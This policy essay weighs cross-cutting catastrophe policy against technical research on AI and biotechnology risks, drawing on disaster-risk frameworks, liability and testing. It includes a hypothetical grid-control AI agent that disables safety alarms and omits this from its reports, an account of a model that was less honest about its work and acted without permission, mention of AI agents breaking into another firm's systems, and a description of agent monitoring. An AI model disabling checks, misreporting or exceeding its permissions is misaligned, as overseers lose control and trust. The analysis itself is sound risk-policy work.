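# Cross-cutting disaster policy or technical research: priorities for reducing AI and biotechnology risks

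## The two options and what separates them

Artificial intelligence and biotechnology both carry some risk of catastrophe. An AI system might act against its operators' wishes or help someone build a weapon, and a laboratory might make a pathogen more dangerous and then lose control of it. People who want to reduce these risks can work on cross-cutting policy or object-level research. Cross-cutting policy is meant to reduce several catastrophic risks at once, such as a national plan for feeding people after a very large disaster, or rules for emerging technologies in general. Object-level research is technical research on a particular system or threat, such as testing one AI model or developing a way to detect new pathogens.

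Both activities already exist. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the gravest risks of the next 30 years. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, published that assessment, which covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Meanwhile, engineers test AI models and biologists work on detecting pathogens. The choice is about which activity should get the next unit of money, staff or political attention, not how much of each should exist in total.

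Economists call the good done by one more unit of effort its marginal value, as distinct from the average good done so far. The first embankment on a river may save a town, while the fifth adds little, even if embankments have done a lot of good on average. Ajeya (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, applied this reasoning to AI and biology. She put existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something equally permanent) at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but still advised a number of generalists to move from AI to biosecurity, because biosecurity is more neglected and has more straightforward work to do. At the midpoints of her ranges, 25% and 2%, the move does more good only if a person removes a share of the biological risk more than 12.5 times as large as the share of AI risk they would have removed. Her percentages are personal judgements in a short post, but her example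 shows that one more worker can do less good on the bigger problem.

### Disaster risk and its parts

Much of the vocabulary of cross-cutting policy comes from disaster risk reduction, the policy and practice of lowering the chance and harm of disasters by acting on hazards, exposure, vulnerability and the capacity to cope. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) defines disaster risk as the potential loss of life, injury or damage over a given period, expressed as a function of those four factors: R = f(H, E, V, C).

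In a river flood, the hazard is the high water. Exposure is the people, houses and factories on the flood plain. Vulnerability is whatever makes the water more harmful to them, such as weak walls or residents who cannot walk to high ground. Coping capacity is the skill and resources people have to manage the event, such as rescue crews, stores of food and a mayor who has practised an evacuation. Each part offers a different place to act. An embankment keeps the water off the houses, a ban on settlement in the high-risk zone reduces exposure, stronger walls reduce vulnerability, and drills and stockpiles raise capacity. Some risk remains after all of these measures, and the UN experts want emergency services kept ready for this residual risk.

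A laboratory leak has the same four parts, though they behave differently. The hazard is the release of a pathogen, whose danger depends on traits such as its infectiousness, incubation period and fatality rate. Exposure starts with one infected technician and grows with every contact, so it is both a condition for the disaster and a result of it. Vulnerability includes a lack of immunity and crowded housing, and coping capacity includes disease surveillance, hospital beds and factories that can make a vaccine. People also have more control over this hazard than over a flooding river, because a government can forbid an experiment and an engineer can make an escape from the laboratory less likely.

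Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to risk studies for forecasters and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with given resources), warns against putting numbers into the formula. He adds response as a fifth part, since a bad response can make a disaster worse, and uses the formula as a reminder that people could intervene in a catastrophe at several points. He complains that his readers look only at hazards, as if catastrophes struck at random and affected everyone alike. The complaint is plainly right for floods and earthquakes. It is less clear how far it applies to AI, and Cooke himself allows that the model may not translate perfectly to global catastrophes. Exposure is the hardest part to apply, because a hostile and very capable AI system could perhaps reach everyone. Cooke responds by asking how people came to be exposed to something that did not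 exist before, and who could have stopped it along the way.

Disaster risk reduction is in some respects a wider category than cross-cutting policy. It includes measures against a single hazard, such as embankments, and research and assessment are listed in the UN General Assembly report among the measures that reduce disaster risk. So a preference for disaster risk reduction is not enough to decide between policy and research. The UN category is narrower in another respect, because its definition of human-made hazards excludes armed conflict, although most lists of global catastrophes include nuclear war.

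AI does not fit easily into this scheme. The report's examples of technological hazards include dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills, but not AI. The *Thematic Study* from UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk office, nevertheless places both existential risk and technological hazards within the scope of the Sendai Framework, the agreement on disaster risk reduction that states adopted in 2015. The Simon Institute, a think tank on long-term governance, has asked disaster specialists to speak up about AI because it is not clearly the responsibility of any body in governments or the UN system.

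### Global catastrophic and existential risk

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to humanity worldwide. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Neither term has a settled definition, and the choice of definition affects which benefits count in favor of a policy or piece of research.

Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, compare the main definitions of a global catastrophe. One early definition set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Some later authors required the death of at least 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people today, and others required 25% together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Sundaram and Mani concede that such figures are arbitrary, but the differences between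 them are very large. Covid-19, with 7 million recorded deaths and upper estimates of about 20 million, might meet the lowest threshold but falls far short of the others. Even the 1918 influenza killed only 5.4% of the people then alive by the highest estimate, though the Black Death would meet all of these definitions.

The legal definitions in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) set no thresholds. They define global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and the examples of threats include both accidents with emerging technologies and their deliberate misuse. They limit existential risk to human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If an AI system permanently took control of the world but left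 most people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but only a global catastrophe under the statute.

### Four kinds of work

The choice between cross-cutting policy and object-level research mixes two distinctions. The first is between policy, which changes what people do through rules, plans and budgets, and research, which produces knowledge and tools. The second is between work on many risks and work on one, which is close to the distinction between broad and targeted interventions. Combining the two gives four kinds of work.

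| | Against many risks | Against one risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | A national catastrophe plan | A law on frontier AI |
| **Research** | A study of how disasters cascade | A test of an AI model's dangerous abilities |

The U.S. Code provides a model for the national plan. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to supplement each federal interagency operational plan with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe: food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The planners must assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are badly hit or barely working, and that the armed forces cannot do much to help. These assumptions apply whether a virus, a war or an AI system caused the damage. The only new authority the statute gives the Secretary is to coordinate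 and facilitate the assessments and reports, so this part of the law adds no power to stop a dangerous experiment or the release of an AI model.

A law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, would address the hazard. It might require developers to test a model before release and report serious incidents to a regulator. To test for dangerous abilities, researchers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network or answering questions relevant to making a pathogen, and record how often it succeeds.

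Research that addresses many risks at once is the kind of work people most easily overlook. The priorities of IRDR (2026), an international disaster research programme, include modelling cascading risks, where one disaster sets off another, and compound risks, where several combine. For CSER's *Hazards with escalation potential*, a briefing note on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, researchers reviewed a UN catalogue of 302 hazards and identified 10 that could escalate worldwide. They also named climate change and AI. They relied on a literature review, a survey and consultations, so the list reflects expert judgement more than observed cascades. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets by 2075* uses a model to project 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075, maps them onto five narrative scenarios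 and recombines them to examine what happens when shocks coincide.

The boxes overlap. RAND's assessment is research on many risks, but it exists because Congress passed a law. Legislators can use test results to decide where to set a threshold. What counts as "one risk" also depends on how narrowly risks are defined, since a law on AI might reduce both the chance that a system escapes control and the chance that a terrorist gets help with a pathogen. The grid is still useful because it shows that the usual question compares opposite corners, top left with bottom right, which differ in two ways, and that many arguments address only one of those differences.

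One argument for policy over research is that laws bind every developer and research findings don't. If this is sound, it supports a frontier AI law as much as a general catastrophe plan, so it doesn't by itself show that the catastrophe plan is better than AI testing. In an invented example, the next million dollars does 10 units of good if spent on the AI law, 6 on AI testing, 4 on the catastrophe plan and 2 on the study of cascades. Policy then beats research against one risk (10 to 6) and against many (4 to 2), but AI testing beats the catastrophe plan (6 to 4).

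The same problem affects the argument that work against many risks is better because nobody knows which catastrophe will come. It supports studying cascades as much as writing a catastrophe plan, so it isn't enough to show that cross-cutting policy is better than object-level research. To show that, advocates can argue that a catastrophe plan does more good than an AI law, and that an AI law does more good than AI testing. They can also argue that a catastrophe plan does more good than studying cascades, which in turn does more good than AI testing. Or they can compare a catastrophe plan with AI testing directly.

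### Three claims of different strength

The mildest claim is that cross-cutting policy deserves more money and work than it gets. There is decent evidence that it gets little of either for the size of the problem. Sundaram and Mani report that governments and international bodies mostly deal with catastrophic risks hazard by hazard, and give less systematic attention to the drivers and vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe. Many advocates ask only for more attention to cross-cutting policy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a summary of a report by Rumtin Sepasspour, recommends that experts study such policy, funders support it and policymakers develop it. Carson and Rogers, two former US lawmakers, urged Congress in an op-ed to pass the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which they also presented as a needed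 addition. One can accept all of this and still believe that technical research deserves an even larger increase.

A stronger claim is that cross-cutting policy is worth more at the margin than technical research. Neglect alone cannot establish this, because a field may be neglected when its problems are hard to make progress on, and technical research may be neglected too. The claim needs an estimate of what additional resources would achieve in each field, measured by the same outcome. If that outcome is preventing extinction, the estimate has to include how much a plan that saves many lives after a catastrophe would also reduce extinction risk, which may be a little or a lot. The ranking may also change as funding grows. The best opportunities in catastrophe planning are funded first, so the marginal value falls, and a ranking that was right for the first ten million dollars may be wrong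 for the next hundred million.

The strongest claim is that cross-cutting policy should come first for everyone. It would have to hold for a health ministry, a small foundation and a machine-learning researcher, despite their very different situations.

A government already runs emergency services and can make law. It also benefits from disaster planning even if civilisation is never threatened, since a plan for distributing food and water is useful after a hurricane too. But much of the gain from preventing a global catastrophe goes to other countries and future generations, and a government answerable to today's voters may not pay for that. Political attention is often its scarcest resource. A parliament with time for one bill this year may have to choose between a catastrophe plan and a frontier AI law, a choice that doesn't involve technical research.

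A foundation cannot pass either bill, but it can pay people to draft one and argue for it. The value of that grant is the increase in the bill's chance of passing multiplied by the good the bill would do. Even a small increase could be worth a lot if the bill would change how a government spends billions, but the grant achieves little if the government was going to act anyway. A grant for AI testing pays for the work directly, although the results may be useless or ignored. The foundation must also consider what other donors already fund, because its money matters most for work they don't support.

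For a researcher, the choice depends mainly on skills. Someone with ten years in machine learning may be very good at testing models and mediocre at emergency planning, while an experienced civil servant may be the reverse. Ajeya addressed her advice to generalists and remarked that straightforward work in AI is hard to find, especially outside technical safety, so technical specialists are in a different position. A specialist can, without contradiction, believe that her government should spend its next million on a catastrophe plan and continue testing models herself.

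## How cross-cutting policy would reduce risks from AI and biotechnology

A single policy can lower several risks in two ways. It can weaken a risk factor, which is a condition that makes many catastrophes more likely without directly causing them. Or it can strengthen a capacity that people would need in many disasters, such as the ability to distribute food during a power outage. The first approach helps mostly before anything has gone wrong and the second mostly afterwards.

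War between great powers is a common example of a risk factor. Two governments that expect to fight each other have a reason to deploy new AI systems before engineers have finished testing them and to start secret biological weapons programmes. They are also less likely to warn each other about an accident. A treaty that makes such a war less likely could therefore lower the risks from AI and from pathogens even if it mentions neither.

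Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war over some period. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% in peace and 3% in war, and the chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.5% in peace and 1% in war. The overall risks are then 1.4% for AI and 0.6% for pandemics. Halving the chance of war lowers them to 1.2% and 0.55%, which reduces the total by 0.25 percentage points. A measure that cut the AI risk by a quarter without changing the chance of war would reduce the total by 0.35 points. Whether preventing war is the better investment therefore depends on how strongly war affects each risk and how hard it is to make war less likely, not just on the fact that war affects both. This comparison leaves out the other benefits of avoiding a great-power war, which are enormous.

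*A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) lists geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement as common drivers of these threats. Most people would welcome less geopolitical competition, but few governments will give up growth to make a pandemic less likely. Policy on growth and technology has to change which technologies people develop and how, so it begins to resemble regulation of particular technologies.

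AI can be a risk factor as well as a hazard. In the 2023 briefing *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, researchers from CSER, UNDRR and other bodies argue that AI could help people make more dangerous pathogens and could inadvertently escalate tensions between states. If so, a law that deals only with AI would also lower the risk of pandemics and war, giving it some of the breadth that makes cross-cutting policy attractive.

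The case for strengthening shared capacities is that different disasters create similar needs. In a long blackout and in a pandemic, a government has to feed people who can't shop, keep hospitals staffed and tell the public what to do. GCRI argues that it is more efficient to prepare for such needs together. A scheme by Avin and colleagues, described by Sundaram and Mani, helps show where disasters overlap. It divides a catastrophe into the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In a major asteroid impact, crops fail for lack of sunlight, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and people have no way to deflect the asteroid. A very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and cause crops to fail, so a way to produce food without much sun would help in all three cases. It would do little against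 a virus, so planners have to check which steps different disasters share.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that focusing on hazards makes people rule out useful policies too early. This applies fairly well to AI. For example, if engineers can run an electricity grid by hand, faulty software is less dangerous, whether the fault comes from an AI system, a hacker or a programmer's mistake.

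### Sepasspour's all-hazards report

Sepasspour developed these ideas into a policy agenda in a 2023 report for GCRI, which describes the report as the first to apply an all-hazards framework to policy on global catastrophic risk. He knows how governments work from his time in the Australian prime minister's department, but he is also an advocate who went on to co-found Global Shield, which promotes this kind of policy.

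He divides all-hazards policy into two types. Overarching policy treats global catastrophic risk as a single subject, and includes risk assessment, warning protocols, response plans and public communication. Cross-cutting policy deals with an area of government relevant to several of the risks, such as foreign policy, finance, infrastructure or health. His use of "cross-cutting" is narrower than usual, since both types are meant to reduce many risks at once.

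Governments have to handle the two types differently. Overarching policy needs officials who are responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole, and they may have very little money. Policy in an existing area goes through a ministry that already has staff and a budget, but also has other priorities. A health ministry can buy masks for ordinary influenza that will be just as useful against an engineered strain, though it may let the stock run down after a few mild winters. Sepasspour's second type also includes areas that catastrophes would affect, from natural resources to society and culture. That covers almost every department, so the category alone does little to help a finance minister decide what to fund.

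Sepasspour recommends more research, funding and policy development. He also wants policy advocates to demand more all-hazards research from experts and to draft options for policymakers, and he wants experts to study risk factors.

### Horizon scanning and risk registers

Applying the agenda to two hypothetical cases makes it easier to judge. In the first, a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to maintain the control software of power grids. After an update, the agent switches off safety alarms that slow its work and omits this from its reports. A fault that the alarms would have caught then blacks out much of a continent for weeks. In the second, researchers alter an influenza virus to learn how it might spread among mammals. A technician catches it and travels home before he feels ill.

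The second case has a partial precedent. According to the CSER briefing, in 2011 two research groups independently made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily among mammals than the natural virus. Their work started a long argument about how governments should control such experiments.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of new risks. Analysts collect research papers, expert opinions and reports of minor incidents, decide which matter, and warn someone who can act. Before the blackout, they might notice that grid companies are giving AI agents access to control software and that similar agents have switched off monitoring in tests. They could warn the energy regulator, which could require grid companies to keep staff able to run the system by hand. Before the pandemic, they might read about the planned experiment in a grant announcement and alert the biosafety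 authority.

Asteroid monitoring shows how well this can work. In late 2024 astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which appeared to have more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. As Sundaram and Mani report, crossing the 1% threshold activated the International Asteroid Warning Network, whose members informed governments and organised further observations. By April 2025 these had ruled out the danger. But astronomers can calculate an orbit and update the probability with every observation, which nobody can do for a grid agent. Analysts therefore have to judge which of many worrying signs to pass on, and officials will stop listening if they pass on too many.

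A correct warning can also go unheeded. The CSER briefing gives the example of the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when US regulators and policymakers largely kept their existing positions despite clear signs of instability in the housing market.

Governments hardly need horizon scanning to learn that AI and biotechnology are dangerous in general. United Nations staff drew on over 40 existing reports and on consultations to list more than 100 candidate risks for the *UN Global Risk Report*, which is based on data collected in 2024. Their final selection included AI and other frontier technologies, biological risks and a new pandemic. Analysts could still warn about a particular agent or experiment, but such warnings are much harder to produce and often require technical knowledge.

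A risk register lists risks and records how likely and harmful each one is and what people are doing about it. Its most useful entry may be the name of the official responsible for the risk. In the AI example, the energy ministry may leave control software to the digital ministry, which may leave blackouts to the energy ministry. If the register names the energy minister, she has to explain every year what she has done about AI in control rooms. For the altered virus, the register should name someone responsible for preventing a leak, since the health ministry may plan only for what to do after one.

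An owner without money or legal powers can do little except write the annual explanation, and may also lack the knowledge to judge the risk. CSER's *Managing global catastrophic risks* lists a lack of technical expertise, slow adaptation to new issues and a failure of imagination among the common weaknesses of public administrations. It adds that politicians often have too little incentive to think about the long term. Naming an owner improves that incentive somewhat but doesn't provide the missing expertise.

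A register can also mislead if its entries don't define the event. Sundaram and Mani report a dispute in which Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, against Ord's 1 in 10,000. Cassidy and Mani conclude that estimates like Ord's cause governments to neglect volcanoes. But both numbers could be right, because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, whereas the CSER briefing gives 1 in 6 as the chance of any eruption of magnitude 7 or greater. An official who saw only "volcano" and a probability could rank the risk near the top or bottom of the list, depending on which estimate was listed.

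### Duties, licences and liability

Safety, reporting and licensing duties can apply to several technologies at once. A law might require anyone whose work could cause mass casualties to assess the danger, report serious incidents and obtain a licence for the riskiest activities. An AI company would then have to submit test results before connecting an AI agent to a power grid. If the agent had already switched off an alarm at a small power station, the company would have to report it, and the regulator could warn other customers. Researchers planning risky work on a virus would need a licence before starting, and the regulator could refuse it or require a more secure laboratory. If a technician were exposed to the virus, the researchers would have to report it immediately, perhaps early enough for the technician to be isolated.

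Such a law would rely heavily on object-level research. Legislators can write "could cause mass casualties" into a statute, but someone still has to decide what tests an AI agent must pass and which changes to a virus are too dangerous. If no test can detect an agent that switches off alarms and hides that it has done so, a licence may give false reassurance. The general law would still have some value, since it would give the regulator power to demand tests and stop the work when the results are bad.

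International rules for disease outbreaks show how reporting duties can fail. Under the International Health Regulations, states must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may become a public health emergency of international concern. The director-general decides whether to declare one. A declaration leads to recommendations, which states are free to ignore. The regulations also require states to prepare for such events, but no body enforces this duty. Sundaram and Mani cite a study by Aavitsland and colleagues which found that many countries had applied the regulations only in part, knew too little about them or deliberately disregarded them.

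The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no system for verifying that states comply. A general law on dangerous technologies would also be hard to enforce if developers could move their work to a country with no inspectors. Terrorists would not apply for a licence, but the law could still make their work harder by requiring laboratories and suppliers to check their customers.

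Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it. Legislators don't need to know which precautions are best, and the same rule can apply to a software company and a laboratory. Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but much less well for catastrophes.

Suppose the AI company is worth $10 billion and the blackout would cost $1 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the blackout by one percentage point prevents $10 billion of expected harm. But the company can lose no more than $10 billion, so the precaution saves it only $100 million in expectation. It has no financial reason to spend more than that, although society would gain from spending up to 100 times as much. In general, if an accident has probability p and causes harm H, and the company has assets A, society's expected loss is p × H but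 the company's is at most p × min(H, A). The gap is even wider for a small laboratory that could start a pandemic.

Legislators can narrow the gap by making insurance compulsory. An insurer that might have to pay $50 billion has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for a dangerous agent. But insurers usually set their prices from past losses, and no accidents like these have happened. A catastrophe could also bankrupt an insurer by bringing claims from many customers at once, so insurers are likely to cap payouts or exclude catastrophes. A government can promise to cover the rest, but then taxpayers bear the largest losses and the company's incentive to prevent them weakens again.

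People who sue also have to prove who caused the harm. Investigators might find records of what the grid agent did, but the origin of a virus can remain in dispute for years. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability may still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents. A company that has to pay for a blackout in one city has a reason to fix its agent before the same fault affects a continent.

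### Plans for response and recovery

A response plan settles in advance who takes charge, what supplies they can use and how they will communicate. In the blackout, grid engineers would disconnect the agent, restart power stations by hand and send fuel to hospitals. In the pandemic, health officials would trace contacts, limit gatherings and arrange to develop and distribute a vaccine. Police, food distributors and local officials would have similar jobs in both cases, so one exercise could train them for either.

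A plan for natural pandemics would probably cover most of what an engineered pandemic requires. Sundaram and Mani expect the health response to a deliberate human pandemic to largely follow the WHO's ordinary pandemic system, plus an investigation into who was responsible. UN disarmament officials have coordinated a Bio-Emergency Management Framework to organise the many bodies that would respond to an attack, but it is informal and non-binding.

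Exercises can reveal gaps in a plan. FEMA and NASA have held five rounds of asteroid exercises. According to Sundaram and Mani, these and other exercises showed a need for better international coordination, and two international networks followed, including the one that monitored the asteroid 2024 YR4. Coordination was much worse during the Covid-19 pandemic, when national governments mostly acted on their own.

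A plan would fail in the blackout if it relied on the systems the agent had damaged. Emergency workers can't start if they need the internet to find their instructions, and engineers who have never restarted a grid by hand may take weeks to learn. An agent that still had access could also undo their repairs, which planners don't have to consider after a storm. In the pandemic, the virus might reach many countries before doctors recognised it. Hospitals with plenty of beds would help the sick but do little to stop transmission. The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 shows the harm a late start can do. More than 11,000 people died, and the CSER briefing reports that both the WHO and the affected countries were slow to recognise and respond to the outbreak.

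### The Sendai Framework and the UN's list of hazards

The Sendai Framework runs from 2015 to 2030 and is voluntary. States agree to reduce disaster deaths and losses, adopt national strategies and strengthen their ability to assess risk from all hazards. They report progress to the UN against shared targets. UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) notes that the framework applies to natural and man-made hazards, including technological and biological ones. A laboratory leak is clearly covered, and a dangerous AI system very probably is too. But a state can adopt a national strategy that covers only floods and earthquakes and still report progress.

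The framework's targets are a poor measure of progress on global catastrophes, as its figures for deaths show. The United Nations reports 1.62 disaster deaths per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 and 0.82 in 2014–2023. The later decade includes Covid-19, whose 7 million recorded deaths average nearly 9 per 100,000 people a year over ten years, given a world population of about 8 billion. That is more than ten times the reported rate, so the UN figure must leave out most of those deaths. Even a complete count of past deaths wouldn't show whether a future catastrophe had become less likely.

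UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, written by the Simon Institute at UNDRR's request, sets out 30 strategies for governing advances in AI and biotechnology. It assumes that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits but no longer are, and that governments increasingly struggle to keep up with technological change. The UN's 2023 midterm review of the Sendai Framework cites the study several times, so the subject has reached official disaster policy. But these strategies are much closer to targeted policy than a general catastrophe plan is, and someone could adopt all 30 without being convinced that general disaster preparedness should come first.

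UNDRR's standard list of hazards gives AI much less attention. Each of its original 302 entries had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable location and duration, and be something people can act against. The compilers excluded compound and cascading hazards, underlying drivers such as climate change, and complex human activities that they couldn't reduce to a few distinct hazards. These rules make sense for a reference list, but they make AI difficult to include because it can cause harm in many different ways and places.

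This was the list from which the CSER researchers and their colleagues picked ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. They based the selection on their survey of experts. From its 254 usable responses, they calculated what share of the people who assessed each hazard thought it could escalate. All 26 who assessed international armed conflict thought so, which gave it a score of 100%. For flash floods, 38 agreed and 39 disagreed, a score of 49%. The researchers dropped hazards with fewer than five responses and selected the ten with the highest agreement:

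- gases and fine particles from volcanic eruptions
- deadly pandemics
- microbes that resist drugs
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter they could cause
- radioactive materials
- breakdowns of infrastructure, such as power and communication networks
- attacks on the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet) and failures of it
- wars between states
- damage to the environment caused by war

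Agreement is an odd basis for choosing priorities. A hazard that all of five experts think could escalate scores higher than one that 90 out of 100 think could, and the score doesn't measure probability or the number of likely deaths. That may be why the ten include both harmful algal blooms and nuclear winter. AI and climate change couldn't be among them because neither was on the original list. Respondents pointed out these omissions, and the researchers discussed both separately as drivers that could create or amplify other hazards.

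They also suggested that their findings could inform the next edition of the list. That edition, PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), lists 281 hazards, including blackouts, malware and failures of critical infrastructure, but still has no entry named for AI. A planner who relies on it could prepare thoroughly for the effects of the faulty grid agent without considering the agent itself. The altered virus is easier to match to an entry, since the list includes pandemic influenza and biological agents.

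UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review to help prepare the 2023 briefing. The review adds a fuller account of who governs catastrophic risks, but it contains no new survey and doesn't change the ten selected hazards. It identifies both a habit of dealing with these risks one hazard at a time and significant gaps in the international governance of AI. A government may fix one of these shortcomings without fixing the other.

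### *Future Proof*

Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther wrote *Future Proof* (2021) for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Future Proof* proposes ways to manage extreme risks across the UK government, including a chief risk officer, as well as separate measures for biosecurity and AI. It recommends that companies that make synthetic DNA screen every order for dangerous pathogens. It also recommends that the government track progress in AI research more closely and hire more technical experts in the field.

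A chief risk officer might have noticed that no ministry was responsible for AI agents in grid control rooms, but would have needed technical experts to judge whether this agent was safe. DNA screening would probably not have stopped the influenza researchers, because they could have been legitimate customers, but it could stop a terrorist from ordering parts of the same virus. Sepasspour looks for policies that cover many risks, while Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther combine general reforms with measures against particular threats.

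## What research on particular AI and biological systems contributes

Research on particular AI and biological systems produces measurements of danger, protective tools and safer designs. It can supply information that policymakers lack. A regulator who wants to refuse a licence for a dangerous AI model must be able to tell that it is dangerous, and a health ministry can't respond to a new virus that no laboratory has noticed.

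A measurement, such as a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities, shows how large a hazard is, but it lowers risk only if someone acts on the result. Protective tools, such as software that monitors an AI agent and shuts it down, or the Covid-19 vaccines, limit the harm from a hazard that still exists. A safer design changes the hazard itself. For example, developers can train a model to ask permission before it goes beyond its instructions, and virologists can do many experiments with a modified virus that enters cells but can't copy itself.

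*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's dangerous abilities as the hazard and likens AI companies' tests to hazard analysis in safety engineering. It also distinguishes measures that apply to a whole class of AI risks, such as checking customers' identities, from measures that interrupt a particular chain of events. So even people who work only on AI have to choose between broad and narrow work.

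### From a test result to a release decision

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of how a measurement can change what a company does. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach this level.

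According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and began to monitor all use of Astra that involved tools. The monitor inspects activity inside the model at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

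By 3 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model with extra protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of stored copies of the model, an alignment test that blocks internal use until the model passes, and monitoring of outside customers' sessions whenever Astra uses tools. The tests were not the only reason for these changes, as OpenAI also cites the events of July, when its own AI agents broke into another company's systems.

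OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about how a company would treat a dangerous model that customers wanted badly.

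*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model, trained for long tasks, that behaved badly during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. Staff paused access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI found that when they improved the model's results on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. This is the company's account of its own work, but the method is sensible, and engineers in other industries also learn from accidents and near misses.

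### What a laboratory trial can measure

AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

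Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished to show whether AI helped. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the other group would finish. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

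The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

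The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the separate steps into one project. The AI models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so a government that relied on the trial in late 2026 to judge how dangerous current models are would be using old evidence. Even so, the trial corrected untested expectations. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both the beginners' ability and how much AI would help them.

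### From a sewage sample to an earlier response

Pathogen-agnostic detection can find viruses that scientists don't already know, while most laboratory tests look for a specific known virus. Technicians collect sewage or nasal swabs and read the genetic fragments in the sample, whatever their source. Software then filters out fragments that match humans, gut bacteria and familiar viruses. It flags a sequence that resembles a dangerous family of viruses, shows signs of engineering, or makes up a larger share of the sample every week. The last signal is the most general, because the share will grow for anything that spreads through a population, including a virus nobody anticipated.

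A laboratory can detect a spreading virus earlier by reading more fragments. Suppose it reads N fragments a week and a share p of the local population is infected. The expected number of fragments from the virus is N × a × p, where a depends on how much virus each patient sheds. The laboratory notices the virus once this number passes some minimum, so reading ten times as many fragments lets it notice the virus when a tenth as many people are infected. If infections double every d days, that happens d × log₂(10), or about 3.3d, days earlier. With a doubling time of four days, the laboratory notices the virus about 13 days earlier.

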